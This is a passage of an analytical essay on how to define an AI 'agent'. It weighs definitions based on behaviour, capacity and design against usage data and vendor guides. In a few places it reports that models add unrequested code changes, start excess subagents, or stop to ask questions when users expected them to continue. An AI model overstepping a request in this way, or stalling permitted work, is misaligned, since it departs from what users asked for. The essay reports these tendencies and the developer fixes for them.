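A regulator or testing laboratory could fix the mixture of requests, just as official fuel-economy figures for cars come from a standard driving cycle. The verdict would then not change when users changed their habits. This would work for many purposes, but the verdict would depend on which requests the laboratory chose. In the invented example, a laboratory that chose 90% weather questions would disagree with one that chose 95%.

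Requiring B on every request avoids the question of the mixture but excludes nearly every system. To pass, a system would have to take many steps even to answer "what is 2 + 2?", so the rule would favour inefficient systems. A pass would also be hard to establish. *SoK* (2025), a paper on the security of agents, treats predicting whether an agent will take a particular action on an arbitrary input as equivalent to the halting problem, which is to determine whether a program will ever stop. No general method solves that problem for all programs. The equivalence assumes unlimited memory and running time, whereas a harness with a maximum number of rounds always stops. Even with such a limit, there would be far more possible requests than anyone could test.

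Requiring B on at least one request gives the most useful result of the four, because it doesn't change with the mixture of requests and doesn't exclude every system. It doesn't specify whether someone must actually have made the request. If so, a newly installed assistant isn't an agent until its first user asks for a weekend plan, and it then remains one permanently, even if everyone goes back to asking about rain. If a possible request is enough, the definition depends on what the system could do if asked, which makes it capacity-based. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a later edition of the catalogue of agent products, words its criterion in terms of capacity, covering systems "reliably capable of at least three autonomous tool calls".

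### Scoring by degree

A scale doesn't require saying where agents begin, but a score based on behaviour still varies with the request, just as a verdict does. If each tool call earned one point, the assistant in the invented example would score 1 for the weather request and 21 for the weekend request. Giving the assistant a single score would mean choosing the highest, lowest, typical or average, which brings back the same four rules. Bent's framework has this problem at two points, because the minimum requirement of goal-directed behaviour and some of the levels above it both depend on what a system does.

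Some criteria on these scales come close to describing the request itself, such as complex goals without instructions, which is on Kapoor and colleagues' list. The user decides how many instructions to give, so the same assistant scores higher when a user writes "plan the trip" than when the user lists the train, the hotel and the restaurant to book.

How a system is classified can also depend on how closely its user supervises it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels by the user's role in a task, from operator to observer. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in over 40%. Under the five-level scheme, the same product could therefore have different levels for different customers, and its level might rise as a customer got used to it.

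Setting a minimum degree of agency doesn't stop the classification from depending on what a system is asked to do. The first edition of *The AI Agent Index* excluded systems that weren't meaningfully more agentic than ChatGPT-4o. But ChatGPT-4o also takes unstructured prompts, so anyone comparing a system with it by behaviour has to specify what both are asked to do.

One way to address this problem is to score individual actions rather than the whole system. Anthropic had Claude rate the autonomy of individual tool calls from 1 to 10 and averaged the ratings for groups of similar actions. Restaurant reservations averaged around 3 or 4, and data science competition entries averaged above 6. Anthropic did not combine these averages into a score for Claude, and warns that averages can hide the most extreme uses.

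Another approach is to assess an agent's code instead of its behaviour. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* scores the orchestration code, the ordinary code that runs the agent, without giving the agent any task. The stated advantages are lower cost and less risk than watching the agent at work. The score also has the advantage of staying the same whatever users request, but only because it measures how the agent is built.

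The answer could also be a range. "Between 1 and 21 tool calls, depending on the request" describes the invented assistant better than any single number, but it doesn't determine whether the assistant is an agent.

### Acting and being disposed to act

Someone defending a behaviour-based definition can argue that the chat assistant is an agent even while it answers the weather question. On this view, calling something an agent describes how it is disposed to behave, just as a glass is fragile even while it sits safely on a shelf. The assistant would plan and act over many steps if somebody gave it a goal that needed them. Similarly, a surgeon is still an agent while telling a colleague the time, even though this takes only one step and the question determines what that step is.

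This reply does produce a single verdict, but it changes the definition. The log of a weather run no longer counts against the assistant, and an assessor has to find out what the system would do with a request it hasn't received. That is a capacity-based definition in all but name. (Strictly speaking, a capacity concerns what a system could do and a disposition concerns what it would do. A system that could plan a weekend but always refuses has the capacity without the disposition.)

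The change is fairly natural. Abel and colleagues define agency as "a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal", and report that biologists and philosophers typically use the word in roughly this way. The argument only concerns definitions that rely on actual behaviour, so anyone who already defined "agent" by capacity has no reason to object to it.

There is some evidence that language models have a stable disposition of this sort. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measured models' goal-directedness separately from their performance. Goal-directedness was relatively consistent across tasks that required information gathering, cognitive effort or execution, and across tasks that combined them. No model reached the maximum, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two of Google's Gemini models came closest. These models are now old. Goal-directedness only shows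 up on tasks that have a goal, so the finding has little bearing on narrow requests. The paper also raises the possibility that language models "aren't best understood as agents at all".

The comparison with people is also weaker than it looks. The surgeon had plans before the colleague asked the question and returned to them afterwards. Anyone who watched the surgeon for a day would see plenty of planning and adjusting, and could call the surgeon an agent without any theory of dispositions. The chat assistant, much like Franklin and Graesser's payroll program, does nothing between requests, so watching it for a day would mostly show what its users wanted.

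Systems with a standing task are closer to the surgeon. In Anthropic's data, some systems that regularly check whether other software is working properly received some of the highest autonomy ratings. Such a system might qualify as an agent on its behaviour alone, provided that nobody also uses it for simple requests such as looking up the weather.

### Command shells accept almost anything too

A command shell, the program that runs commands typed into a computer, accepts both a one-word command that prints the date and a script that runs for a week. An interpreter for the programming language Python can run a line of arithmetic or an entire chess program. Neither has caused much argument about whether it is an agent, which suggests that a wide range of valid inputs alone doesn't make language model systems hard to classify.

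The difference appears when a request leaves out the steps. Suppose that a user types these three lines into a Unix shell, on a computer that has a program called `weather`:

```
weather Lisbon
for city in Lisbon Nice Malaga; do weather $city; done
find me somewhere sunny to spend the weekend
```

The first line runs the weather program once and the second runs it three times. The shell also accepts the third line, because `find` happens to be a real command for searching folders. It looks for folders or files called "me", "somewhere", "sunny" and so on, and prints an error for each one that doesn't exist.

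In the second line, the user supplied all the steps, including the list of cities. The shell carries out the steps of such a script without choosing them, however long the script is. It lacks B on every input, so a behaviour-based definition can classify it without difficulty. A language model system has to come up with its own steps for the weekend. *SoK* describes such a system as executing a program that it assembles at run time from natural-language prompts, whereas traditional software executes existing code.

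A shell can also start Codex, and the resulting run would have B. But Codex chooses the steps, and a shell on a computer without Codex can't do the same. Similarly, an interpreter running a planning program gets the ability to plan from its input, whereas the prompt "find me somewhere sunny to spend the weekend" doesn't contain a planner.

Even before language models, users could tell software what they wanted without specifying the steps. A query in the database language SQL states which records the user wants, and the database works out how to fetch them. Planning programs have long accepted a goal and searched for actions that would achieve it. These programs take particular kinds of goals, written in a fixed notation, so a designer knows in advance what kinds of problems they will plan for.

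*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues that the properties of agents are old and that only their combination in a single general-purpose system is new. Long-running services already persisted, background programs already acted without prompting, and planners already pursued objectives. The argument from unstructured prompts needs only two older properties, the shell's openness to input and the planner's ability to choose steps. A shell alone never has B, while a planner has it on most of the problems it receives. The chat assistant can choose steps but also receives requests that leave it nothing to choose, so it has B on some runs and not on others.

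### When the weather lookup fails

The weather question has taken one tool call so far because the weather service was working. In another invented case, the service is down:

```
get_current_weather("San Francisco")       error: service unavailable
get_current_weather("San Francisco, CA")   error: service unavailable
web_search("San Francisco weather now")    five links
open_page(first link)                      yesterday's forecast
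open_page(second link)                     18 degrees, fog
```

The model responded to each error with another call. The machine learning researcher Gaël Varoquaux describes such systems as starting from a problem in plain English and adapting their strategy to the tools' responses. Here the system took five steps, chose most of them based on earlier results, and kept to its goal throughout. It acted as an agent to answer a narrow question that took only one call the next day, when the service was running again.

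An open-ended request can also lead a system to stop and ask a question instead of acting. An assistant told to organise a weekend may ask which weekend the user means and end its run without calling any tools. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Anthropic counts these pauses as the system limiting its own autonomy, but acknowledges that stopping to ask is, in a sense, also a form of agency.

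Given cases like these, the argument's conclusion would be more accurate if it said that a behaviour-based definition classifies individual runs. The system and the request don't determine whether a run has B, because that also depends on the state of the weather service and on chance, since models usually choose their tokens with some randomness. Anthropic's *trustworthy agents* similarly attributes an agent's behaviour to four layers working together: the model, the harness, the tools and the environment. The request still belongs in the argument because it is what developers control least. They can test what happens when the weather service is off, but they can't test everything that users might type.

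The rewording makes a single verdict harder to reach, because an assessor now needs a typical environment as well as a typical request. A definition based on dispositions is less affected. On the day the weather service worked, the assistant was just as ready to try a web search if the service failed, although the log of that run contains only one tool call and no sign of this readiness.

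## Evidence that the request changes how one system behaves

One pair of requests is enough to make the argument's third premise true, and developers routinely build systems that do little work on easy requests and much more on hard ones, because extra steps cost money and keep the user waiting. Some of this adjustment comes from training and some from instructions developers write into the prompt. OpenAI has also used a separate program that reads each request and picks a model for it.

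### Training a model to match its effort to the request

Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the choice of model determines how capable the system is and the price of each token, but not how many tokens a request will use. Anthropic trained its models to respond to an effort level, a setting that Claude Code sends with the prompt, to give users some control over the number of tokens. At a high effort level, the model reads more files, runs more tests and checks more of its work before it stops. At a low level, it is more likely to ask the user for missing information than to look for it.

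According to Anthropic, a high effort level generally doesn't make the model pad out a simple task, and its staff watch for "overthinking" during training because it makes results worse. In the company's example, a model plans to investigate three possible causes of a bug, but typically skips the other two if the first check finds the bug. As with the failed weather lookup, the length of the run then depends partly on what the system finds.

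Current Claude models also adjust how much they reason before answering. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that a model may answer a simple factual question with no separate reasoning at all and then reason at length about a difficult bug in the same conversation. The effort level shifts the threshold:

| Effort level | Reasoning |
|---|---|
| Low | Minimal, and none on simple tasks |
| Medium | Moderate, and sometimes none on simple questions |
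| High | On most requests that benefit from it |
| Extra high | More often and in more depth than at high |
| Max | Most often and in most depth, with no limit on length |

No level guarantees that the model will reason on every request. A user can also make reasoning more or less likely by adding "Please think hard before responding" or "Answer directly without deliberating" to a message.

Reasoning is only indirect evidence that a system is acting as an agent, though. A model can work on a mathematical proof for several minutes without calling a tool or doing anything else outside its own text. The amount of reasoning also depends on where a request falls in a conversation. In an agentic loop, the first model call after a new user message typically includes most of the reasoning, and Anthropic notes that reasoning tends to decrease as a conversation grows longer. A fair comparison would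 put both requests at the same point in a conversation.

A request can partly control whether the model calls a tool at all. With Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's leading public model in late 2026, a developer can forbid tool calls or leave the choice to the model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* warns that trying to force a call returns an error. A developer who wants the system to look up the weather in San Francisco can therefore only use the instructions to encourage a tool call.

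The effort level also affects this choice. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* reports that at low effort the model searches less often and answers from memory more often than its predecessor did. The same question might lead to one search at high effort and none at low effort.

### Instructions about how much to do

Training doesn't always get the amount of work right. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes a system that answers research questions by searching the web and other sources. One model, the lead agent, plans the work and starts subagents, which search in parallel, each with its own context window. Early versions made mistakes such as starting 50 subagents for a simple query, or searching endlessly for sources that didn't exist. Such mistakes are expensive, since by Anthropic's figures a system with several agents uses about 15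 times as many tokens as a chat. The developers wrote guidelines into the prompts:

| Request | Agents | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fact-finding | 1 | 3 to 10 |
| Direct comparison | 2 to 4 subagents | 10 to 15 each |
| Complex research | More than 10 subagents | No figure, but a clear division of labour |

If every subagent makes the number of tool calls allotted to it, a comparison takes between 20 and 60 calls in total. The code, tools and instructions are the same in every row, and only the request determines which row applies. However, these figures are targets that Anthropic gave the model, not measurements of what it did.

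The first row also shows that the third premise can be true or false of this system depending on where a definition puts its threshold. Suppose acting as an agent takes at least three tool calls, as in the invented weekend example. If the system follows its guidelines, it then acts as an agent even when it looks up a simple fact, which makes the premise false. The premise is true if the threshold is 20 calls.

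Guides for newer models contain similar corrections. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* reports that GPT-6 Astra may test a small code change more broadly than necessary, and may stop to ask a question when the user expected it to make a reasonable assumption and continue. Claude Fable 5.1 sometimes also fixes nearby code or adds behaviour the user didn't ask for when given an open-ended feature request.

Both companies supply text that developers can paste into their prompts. Anthropic's version tells the model to carry out reversible steps without asking permission, but to report its findings and stop when the user is only asking a question or describing a problem. With that text in the prompt, "why are the login tests failing?" should produce only a diagnosis, while "fix the login tests" should produce a diagnosis followed by edits.

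OpenAI's version tells the model to treat phrases such as "can you..." and "help me..." as instructions to do the work. A user who types "can you sort out why the login tests are failing?" might therefore get a repair under OpenAI's text but a report under the other company's, even if both developers used the same model.

### Routers

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a fast model for most questions, a model that reasoned for longer on harder ones, and a router that chose between them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the router based its choice on the type of conversation, the complexity of the request, the need for tools and any explicit wording such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on signals from real use, including when users switched models, which responses they preferred and how often the answers were correct.

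A router makes it less clear what the "one system" in the third premise is. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) argues that how OpenAI presents GPT-5 blurs the definition of the model, because the public comes to regard the routing and reasoning options as part of it. If the router and both models form a single system, the request changes how that system behaves, as the premise requires. If each model is a separate system, a quick answer and a long one differ partly because different systems produced them.

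Someone who asks whether ChatGPT is an agent presumably means the whole product, including its router. The routing changed as training continued, and once a user reached a usage limit, a smaller version of each model took over. A person could therefore ask the same question twice in one afternoon and get answers from two different models.

OpenAI planned from the start to combine the models into one, and some of the adjustment soon moved from the router into the models. According to OpenAI's description of GPT-5.1, quoted in Willison's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*, the Instant model could choose when to reason before responding. A setting called Auto still routed each query.

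OpenAI later gave users more control over this choice. *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a slider that lets Plus and Pro subscribers set how much thought goes into each response, and a "Think" button for free users. According to OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT, the Instant setting on Plus and Pro does not switch to a higher level for complex requests, even when the user asks it to "think harder". Those words could bring in a different model under the original router, but for these subscribers they are now only part of the prompt. ChatGPT can still switch automatically for safety, and OpenAI describes automatic switching for business accounts separately.

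Developers who build on OpenAI's models can still write their own router. OpenAI lets them raise the reasoning effort partway through a conversation for difficult work and lower it for routine follow-ups.

### Tests that change only the request

The developers' guides mostly describe aims and tendencies and give few numbers. A direct test would keep the model version, effort level, instructions, tools and permissions the same, start every run from the same state, and change only the request. It would also repeat each request many times, because runs differ even under identical conditions. Anthropic notes that from identical starting points one research agent might search three sources and another ten. If two requests were run only once each, a difference of that size between them could easily be chance.

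A small, informal test in *Goals, Not Tasks* compared two kinds of request while keeping the model, tools and instructions the same. Ten runs used a closed task, which was to research two named topics. The other ten used an open goal, which was to help make sure that a document covered "the full landscape", starting with the same sort of named topics. The system never went beyond the two topics in the closed-task runs, but it did in all ten open-goal runs, identifying an average of eight further gaps.

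Chance is not a plausible explanation here, despite the small numbers. If the request made no difference and ten of the 20 runs were going to go further anyway, the probability that all ten would fall in the open-goal group is

```
1 / C(20, 10) = 1 / 184,756
```

The result gives some support to the third premise but little evidence about initiative, because the model did roughly what the user asked in both conditions. The open request was for full coverage and named two topics only as a starting point, so a model that stopped after two would have left the job unfinished. The closed request named two topics, and the model covered them.

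The post also gives no count of steps, so it shows that the scope of the work changed but not whether the number of steps did. The author describes the closed-task research as thorough, and it may have taken many tool calls. In that case, a definition based on the number of steps could class the system as acting as an agent in all 20 runs.

The author then wrote the open goal in three ways: as a structured brief, as a conversational paragraph and as a rough stream of thought. All three led the model beyond the named topics, which suggests that the request's content mattered more than its polish. Earlier, the author had tried changing the instructions instead of the request, such as by calling the model an "advisor" or telling it to "think laterally". None of these changes made it go beyond a closed task.

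Anthropic had more success with instructions to do less. When it told Claude Fable 5.1 to report nearby problems at the end and leave them unfixed, unrequested additions dropped "substantially" with no measurable change in how often the model succeeded, though the guide gives no figures. The two results don't conflict, because they come from different kinds of work, and it may be easier to restrain a model than to make it exceed a narrow request. Either way, a developer's instructions can change what a model does in response to an open-ended request.

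A new model version can have a similar effect. At the higher effort levels in a programming product, Anthropic observed Claude Fable 5.2 starting subagents to review its own work, which Fable 5.1 did not do on the same tasks in the same product. Anyone comparing two requests made a few months apart would first have to rule out a change in model version.

### Why usage records are harder to interpret

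Companies hold records of millions of real runs, far more than any experimenter could produce. In those records, though, the requests, the users, the settings and the model versions all change together. The invented assistant shows how this can mislead. It makes 1 tool call for a weather question and 21 for a weekend plan, and at first 90% of its requests are about the weather. Its average then rises from 3 calls to 5, which could happen in either of two ways:

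```
at first:                      0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 21 = 3.0
more weekend requests:         0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 21 = 5.0
longer runs for each weekend:  0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 41 = 5.0
```

In the second line, people ask more of an unchanged system, while in the third, the system does more in response to the same requests. Recorded averages can't distinguish the two, and in practice both probably happen at once.

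#### Claude Code

In Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, the 99.9th-percentile run had grown by January to at least 60 times the length of the median run. Some of this spread surely comes from the difference between requests for a one-line edit and requests for a whole program, but how much is unclear from the study because the users and their settings also differed.

The study gives one reason to doubt that better models alone caused the growth in long runs. New models arrive on particular dates, so if capability were the only cause, the curve should jump at each release. Instead it rose smoothly. Several other causes remain possible. Experienced users may have trusted the product with larger jobs, and Anthropic was also improving the product from day to day.

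Claude rated the complexity of each goal in a sample of 500,000 interactive sessions. As goals became more complex, users stepped in more often, and Claude's pauses for clarification increased even faster. Because this comparison is within one product, it is better evidence than a comparison between products, although the ratings come from the same family of models that did the work.

Vague requests explain only some of these pauses. When Anthropic grouped the reasons Claude stopped, 13% of the stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches, and 21% were to gather diagnostic information or test results. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may also stop at the wrong moments or because of a product feature, so a pause is not always a response to what the user wrote.

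The study also compared simple and complex tasks across other companies' systems that use Claude. A person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of those on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. This may be because approving every step is impractical when there are hundreds. But the comparison doesn't hold the system fixed, because it covers thousands of customers, and those with complex tasks may have built different systems from those with simple tasks. Claude also sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so both percentages are upper limits.

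Users also change a run after sending the request. People with around ten sessions of experience interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, and more experienced people interrupted it in about 9%, although they also approved more actions automatically. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Changes in the staff, the models and the product could all have contributed.

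Records of use may understate what a system would do with a harder request. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete about half of tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic compares this with a 99.9th-percentile run of about 42 minutes and concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The company notes that the two figures measure different things, because METR's is the time a person would need, not the time the model runs. A fast model could do five hours of human work in well under 42 minutes.

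#### Codex and ChatGPT

Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, used OpenAI's records to study how people use Codex. For brevity, they call Codex an agentic tool and ChatGPT a conversational one, so all use of Codex counts as agentic, whatever the user asked. But in a footnote, they report that 60.3% of turns in Codex and 21.9% of turns in ChatGPT called at least one external tool in the week before June 11, 2026. About two in five Codex turns therefore called no tool.

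This is some of the most direct evidence for the third premise, because each product meets a simple behavioural criterion in some uses but not in others. It is still rough. Johnston and colleagues call tool use an imperfect proxy for agency, since a simple conversation may include a lookup and a long delegated task may need few tools. The percentages also combine people with different plans, models and permissions.

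The study also used a classifier to estimate, from a sample of prompts, how long an experienced person would need for each task. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of sampled individual users who sent at least one request estimated to take eight hours of human work rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. These figures describe what people asked for, not what Codex then did, and the sample covered only users who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data.

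The share of users who send at least one request that large also rises when people send more requests. If 1 request in 100 is that large, a user who sends 10 requests a month has about a 10% chance of sending at least one, and a user who sends 30 has about a 26% chance, even though their requests are equally hard on average. Growing use could therefore account for part of the increase.

Comparing requests within conversations avoids some of these problems. Johnston and colleagues found that the first request in a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to need over an hour of human work. People seem to hand over the largest piece of work first and then ask for refinements. If so, the same system can take a long series of actions at the start of a conversation and make a small correction at the end. However, conversations that reach a fourth request may differ from those that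 end sooner, and the comparison is again between requests rather than the system's runs.

Use of Codex varied widely by type of user. On June 11, 2026, the median OpenAI employee using Codex had it running for 2.5 hours in total. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 hours a day, which is possible because the study adds up runs that overlap. People outside the company used it much less. Johnston and colleagues argue that if adoption depended only on what the model could do, use would look similar wherever the same model was available. OpenAI's staff are not typical users, because they have no usage limits, know the technology well and work for a company that encourages them to use it.

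Two people can also type the same sentence but give the system different prompts. Codex has "skills", which are reusable instructions for a particular kind of work, sometimes with software attached. In one week in June 2026, 96.2% of active Codex users at OpenAI used at least one skill, compared with 25.7% of individual users outside the company. If a user asks for "the monthly report", Codex may follow a long, detailed procedure if the user's team has written a skill for it, or may otherwise ask which report the user means.

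The records don't always match one request to one run, either. At some point in the same June week, 28.6% of OpenAI's users had five or more Codex agents working at once. A user who divides a large project among five agents leaves a record of five medium-sized runs, while another user would leave a record of one long run. According to OpenAI's guide, developers using GPT-6 can also let users send new instructions while the model is working. A run that began with a narrow question may then grow because the user changed the request partway through.

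#### Perplexity

A 2025 study by Yang and colleagues at Perplexity, an AI search company, looked at how people used its browser agent, a system that carries out tasks on websites. According to Johnston and colleagues' summary, people used it from the start for productivity, learning, shopping, media, careers and travel, among other things, and use varied between personal, professional and educational settings. This is good evidence that one system receives very different requests, but the subjects don't show how many steps each request took, since "travel" covers both checking a train time and planning a fortnight in Italy.

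In 2026 Yang and colleagues compared two Perplexity products, Search and the more autonomous Computer, on matched tasks. Computer did substantially more of the work for the user and finished faster. The study kept the task roughly constant and changed the system, which is close to the reverse of what the third premise needs. The result shows that the request alone doesn't determine how much a system does.

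The same study found that Computer expanded the range of tasks people attempted. Users evidently bring larger requests to a system they expect can handle them. A more autonomous product will therefore tend to show longer runs in ordinary usage records, both because it does more with each request and because its users make larger requests.

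## Defining an agent by what the system can do or how it is built

An assistant that counts as an agent because of what it can do or how it is built still counts as one in a week when its users only ask whether it will rain. Either kind of definition can give a whole system a single classification, provided that people agree on how to test what the system can do or on which of its parts matter.

### How the AI Agent Index chose 30 products

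*The 2025 AI Agent Index* applies a mostly capacity-based test to real products. Its researchers declined to choose among the existing definitions of "agent" or to write a new one. Instead, they set four agency criteria, and a product had to meet all of them:

- Autonomy: it can do most of a task independently, though it may still need the user for critical decisions.
- Goal complexity: it can pursue a high-level objective by breaking it into parts and making decisions that depend on one another. In practice, this meant that it could reliably make at least three tool calls on its own and accept a task without step-by-step instructions.
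- Environmental interaction: it can directly make substantial changes to its surroundings. In practice, this meant that it had write access to a computer and could choose its own tools.
- Generality: it can handle under-specified instructions and adapt to new tasks.

All four criteria concern what a product can do, so the product meets them regardless of what its users ask for. Write access also concerns how the product is built, since anyone can check for it without giving the product a task.

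The researchers started with 95 candidates, found by asking ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for significant agents. One request specified systems that were "actually agentic, not just AI chatbots", so the chatbots' interpretation of "agentic" shaped the list before anyone applied the criteria. The final Index has 30 products. Many of the other 65 may also be agents, because a product also had to show some sign of impact, such as 10,000 online searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion. It also had to be publicly available, usable without programming skills and suitable for general tasks. The researchers excluded GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, because they considered it too narrow, but kept Claude Code because it can do other kinds of work by writing code.

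The researchers worked from documentation, websites, demonstrations and correspondence with developers, and ran no experiments on the products. Whether a product counted as "reliably capable" therefore depended on what its developers had made public. A demonstration can show that a product made three tool calls once, but not how often it fails.

Many of the products are kits that businesses use to build their own agents. With the same kit, one customer might build something that answers questions about holiday allowances, and another something that updates sales records whenever an email arrives. The researchers assessed the most capable version that a customer could readily set up. This is much like calling a system an agent if it acts as one on some possible request. The restriction to what a customer could readily set up matters because a customer with enough programming skill could turn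 almost any product into an agent.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* sorts its 30 products by how people use them: 12 chat applications with agentic tools, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for business workflows. It separates browser agents from chat assistants that can search the web because the assistants "primarily perform retrieval and summarization", while browser agents can work in the background and carry out transactions. This distinction depends partly on behaviour, since "primarily perform" describes what the assistants usually do rather than what they can do. But it has little effect on which systems count as agents, because the Index includes ordinary ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as chat applications.

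### Loops, tools and user roles

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use a simpler rule in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. For the purposes of their report, they count a system as an AI agent only if it has a loop in which it plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. They require the loop because it lets a system try different strategies and adapt to what happens, which a single prompt or a fixed workflow doesn't.

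A programmer can usually find the loop by reading the code. But Reid and colleagues point out that chess engines, self-driving cars and rule-based automation also have loops, so they restrict their subject to systems built on language models. They add that a loop isn't enough to make a competent agent, because much of the skill has to come from the model. If a very weak model lost track of the task after two steps, a harness that ran it in a loop would still pass their test but would fail the Index's.

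The loop also doesn't determine what a system can change. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 tools that developers had published for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to language models. It sorted them into perception tools, which read data, such as a weather lookup; reasoning tools, which analyse data; and action tools, which change something outside the model, such as a file or a drone's course. Action tools' share of use rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

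"Use" here means downloads, so a tool counts as used once somebody installs it, even if no model ever calls it. Developers publish tools in packages called servers, and Stein counted each installation of a server as one use of every tool in it. If a server contained nine tools for editing a calendar and one for reading it, a hundred installations would add 900 uses of action tools and 100 uses of a perception tool, even if everyone who installed it only read their calendar. Download figures were available for only about a quarter of the tools.

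This would be poor evidence for a behaviour-based definition, but it is better evidence about capacity, because an installed tool is available whether or not anyone has asked for something that needs it. The trend suggests that more of these systems could now pass a test of write access, especially because much of the growth came from general tools for controlling a browser or a whole computer.

Two systems with identical tools can differ in how often they stop and ask their users. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose a system's autonomy separately from its capability. The paper uses "agency" for the capacity to form and carry out an intention, broadly understood, and "autonomy" for how far a developer has designed a system to work without its user. A system that can only call a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs in the background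 all day without supervision. A system that has many tools but asks for feedback at every turn has more agency and less autonomy than the calculator system.

To show that autonomy can vary on its own, they keep the model, the tools and the computer the same, along with the request, which is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. Only the user's role changes:

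| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the research, and the system suggests searches or summarises a page when asked |
| 2 | Collaborator | They share a plan, divide the tasks, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The system does the planning and the work, and asks the user for advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The system contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants approval |
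| 5 | Observer | The user can read the logs or switch the system off, and nothing else |

A list of a system's models and tools therefore leaves out important parts of how the system is built, namely its instructions, permissions and user interface.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* used these levels and required at least level 2. Many products span more than one level. Claude Code ranges from 1 to 4, because it has one mode in which it mostly discusses plans and another in which it approves its own actions. In a chat product, ordinary conversation may be at level 1 while a "deep research" feature, which carries out a long investigation from one request, is somewhere between 3 and 5. These products meet the minimum only if they are judged by the upper end of their range.

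### What a system would do if its actions had different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions, if those actions had different effects on the world. The definition doesn't mention tools, loops or numbers of steps. A company that sets its prices to make a profit is an agent by this definition, because it would set them differently if it learned that customers cared more about price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

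Their main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can step left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90%. Its chances of getting the cheese are:

```
step right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
step left:  0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30
```

If somebody changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 10%, the two results swap. A mouse that learns this, for example over many trials, and starts stepping left has adapted its policy. A clockwork mouse that always steps right would do equally well in the original set-up, but it wouldn't adapt, so it isn't an agent. Kenton and colleagues also check that moving the cheese no longer affects the mouse's choice once that choice has no effect on where the mouse ends up. This excludes anything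 that changes along with the cheese for reasons unrelated to getting it.

In principle, an experimenter can apply this definition by changing the world and seeing whether the system responds. Kenton and colleagues use the rock to criticise definitions that consider only what a system does, since a lucky fit can then count as a choice. Their own definition also has some surprising results. A thermostat isn't an agent, because it would keep switching on the heater in a cold room even if somebody had rewired the heater to cool. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Like the thermostat, most systems that learn by trial and error aren't agents on their own once training ends and their policy no longer changes.

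A language model has also finished training by the time people use it, but it can read about a change. Suppose a developer adds a line to the tool description saying that the weather function now returns yesterday's figures. If the model starts using a web search instead, it seems to have adapted. But one could object that the rule connecting prompts to outputs hasn't changed and has only received a different prompt. Whether this counts as adapting under the definition depends on whether we treat the tool description as part of the system's policy or as information the policy works on. Kenton and colleagues accept a general form of this problem, since what counts as a decision in their method depends on which variables the experimenter has included.

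### Four hard cases

The definitions agree about Codex repairing a program. They disagree about systems that have some of an agent's features and not others:

| System | The Index's four agency criteria | Loop required | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable assistant that only receives weather questions | Agent | Agent | Agent, if it would adapt |
| Loop capped at one step | Not an agent | Not an agent | Agent, if it would adapt |
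| Read-only permissions | Not an agent | Agent | Agent, if it would adapt |
| Model without tools whose user carries out its instructions | Not an agent | Not an agent | Depends on the variables included |

#### A capable system that only receives weather questions

Suppose a hotel puts the chat assistant on a screen in its lobby, and guests only ask about the weather. The assistant still has its loop and its tools for editing files and sending email, so it is still an agent under the first two definitions. "Agent" seems an odd description of the assistant's job at the hotel, but it makes more sense as a description of the system, since the next guest may ask it to email everyone on the guest list.

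If the hotel removed every tool except the weather lookup, it would have a different system, one with no write access. The Index's criteria would exclude that system, but Reid and colleagues' rule would not, because the loop would remain.

#### A loop capped at one step

A developer can also limit the loop to one round of tool calls, after which the model has to answer. The code still contains the `while`, but nothing repeats, so the system no longer has the loop that Reid and colleagues require. It probably also fails the three-call test, because the Index's criterion requires decisions that depend on one another. A model could request three calls at once, but it would have to choose them all before seeing any results.

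The user can get around much of the cap by typing "go on" after each answer, because the harness sends the earlier conversation back to the model every time. Ten capped runs might then repair auth.ts just as one long run would. The cap also doesn't limit how much a single step can do, and one call is enough to delete a database.

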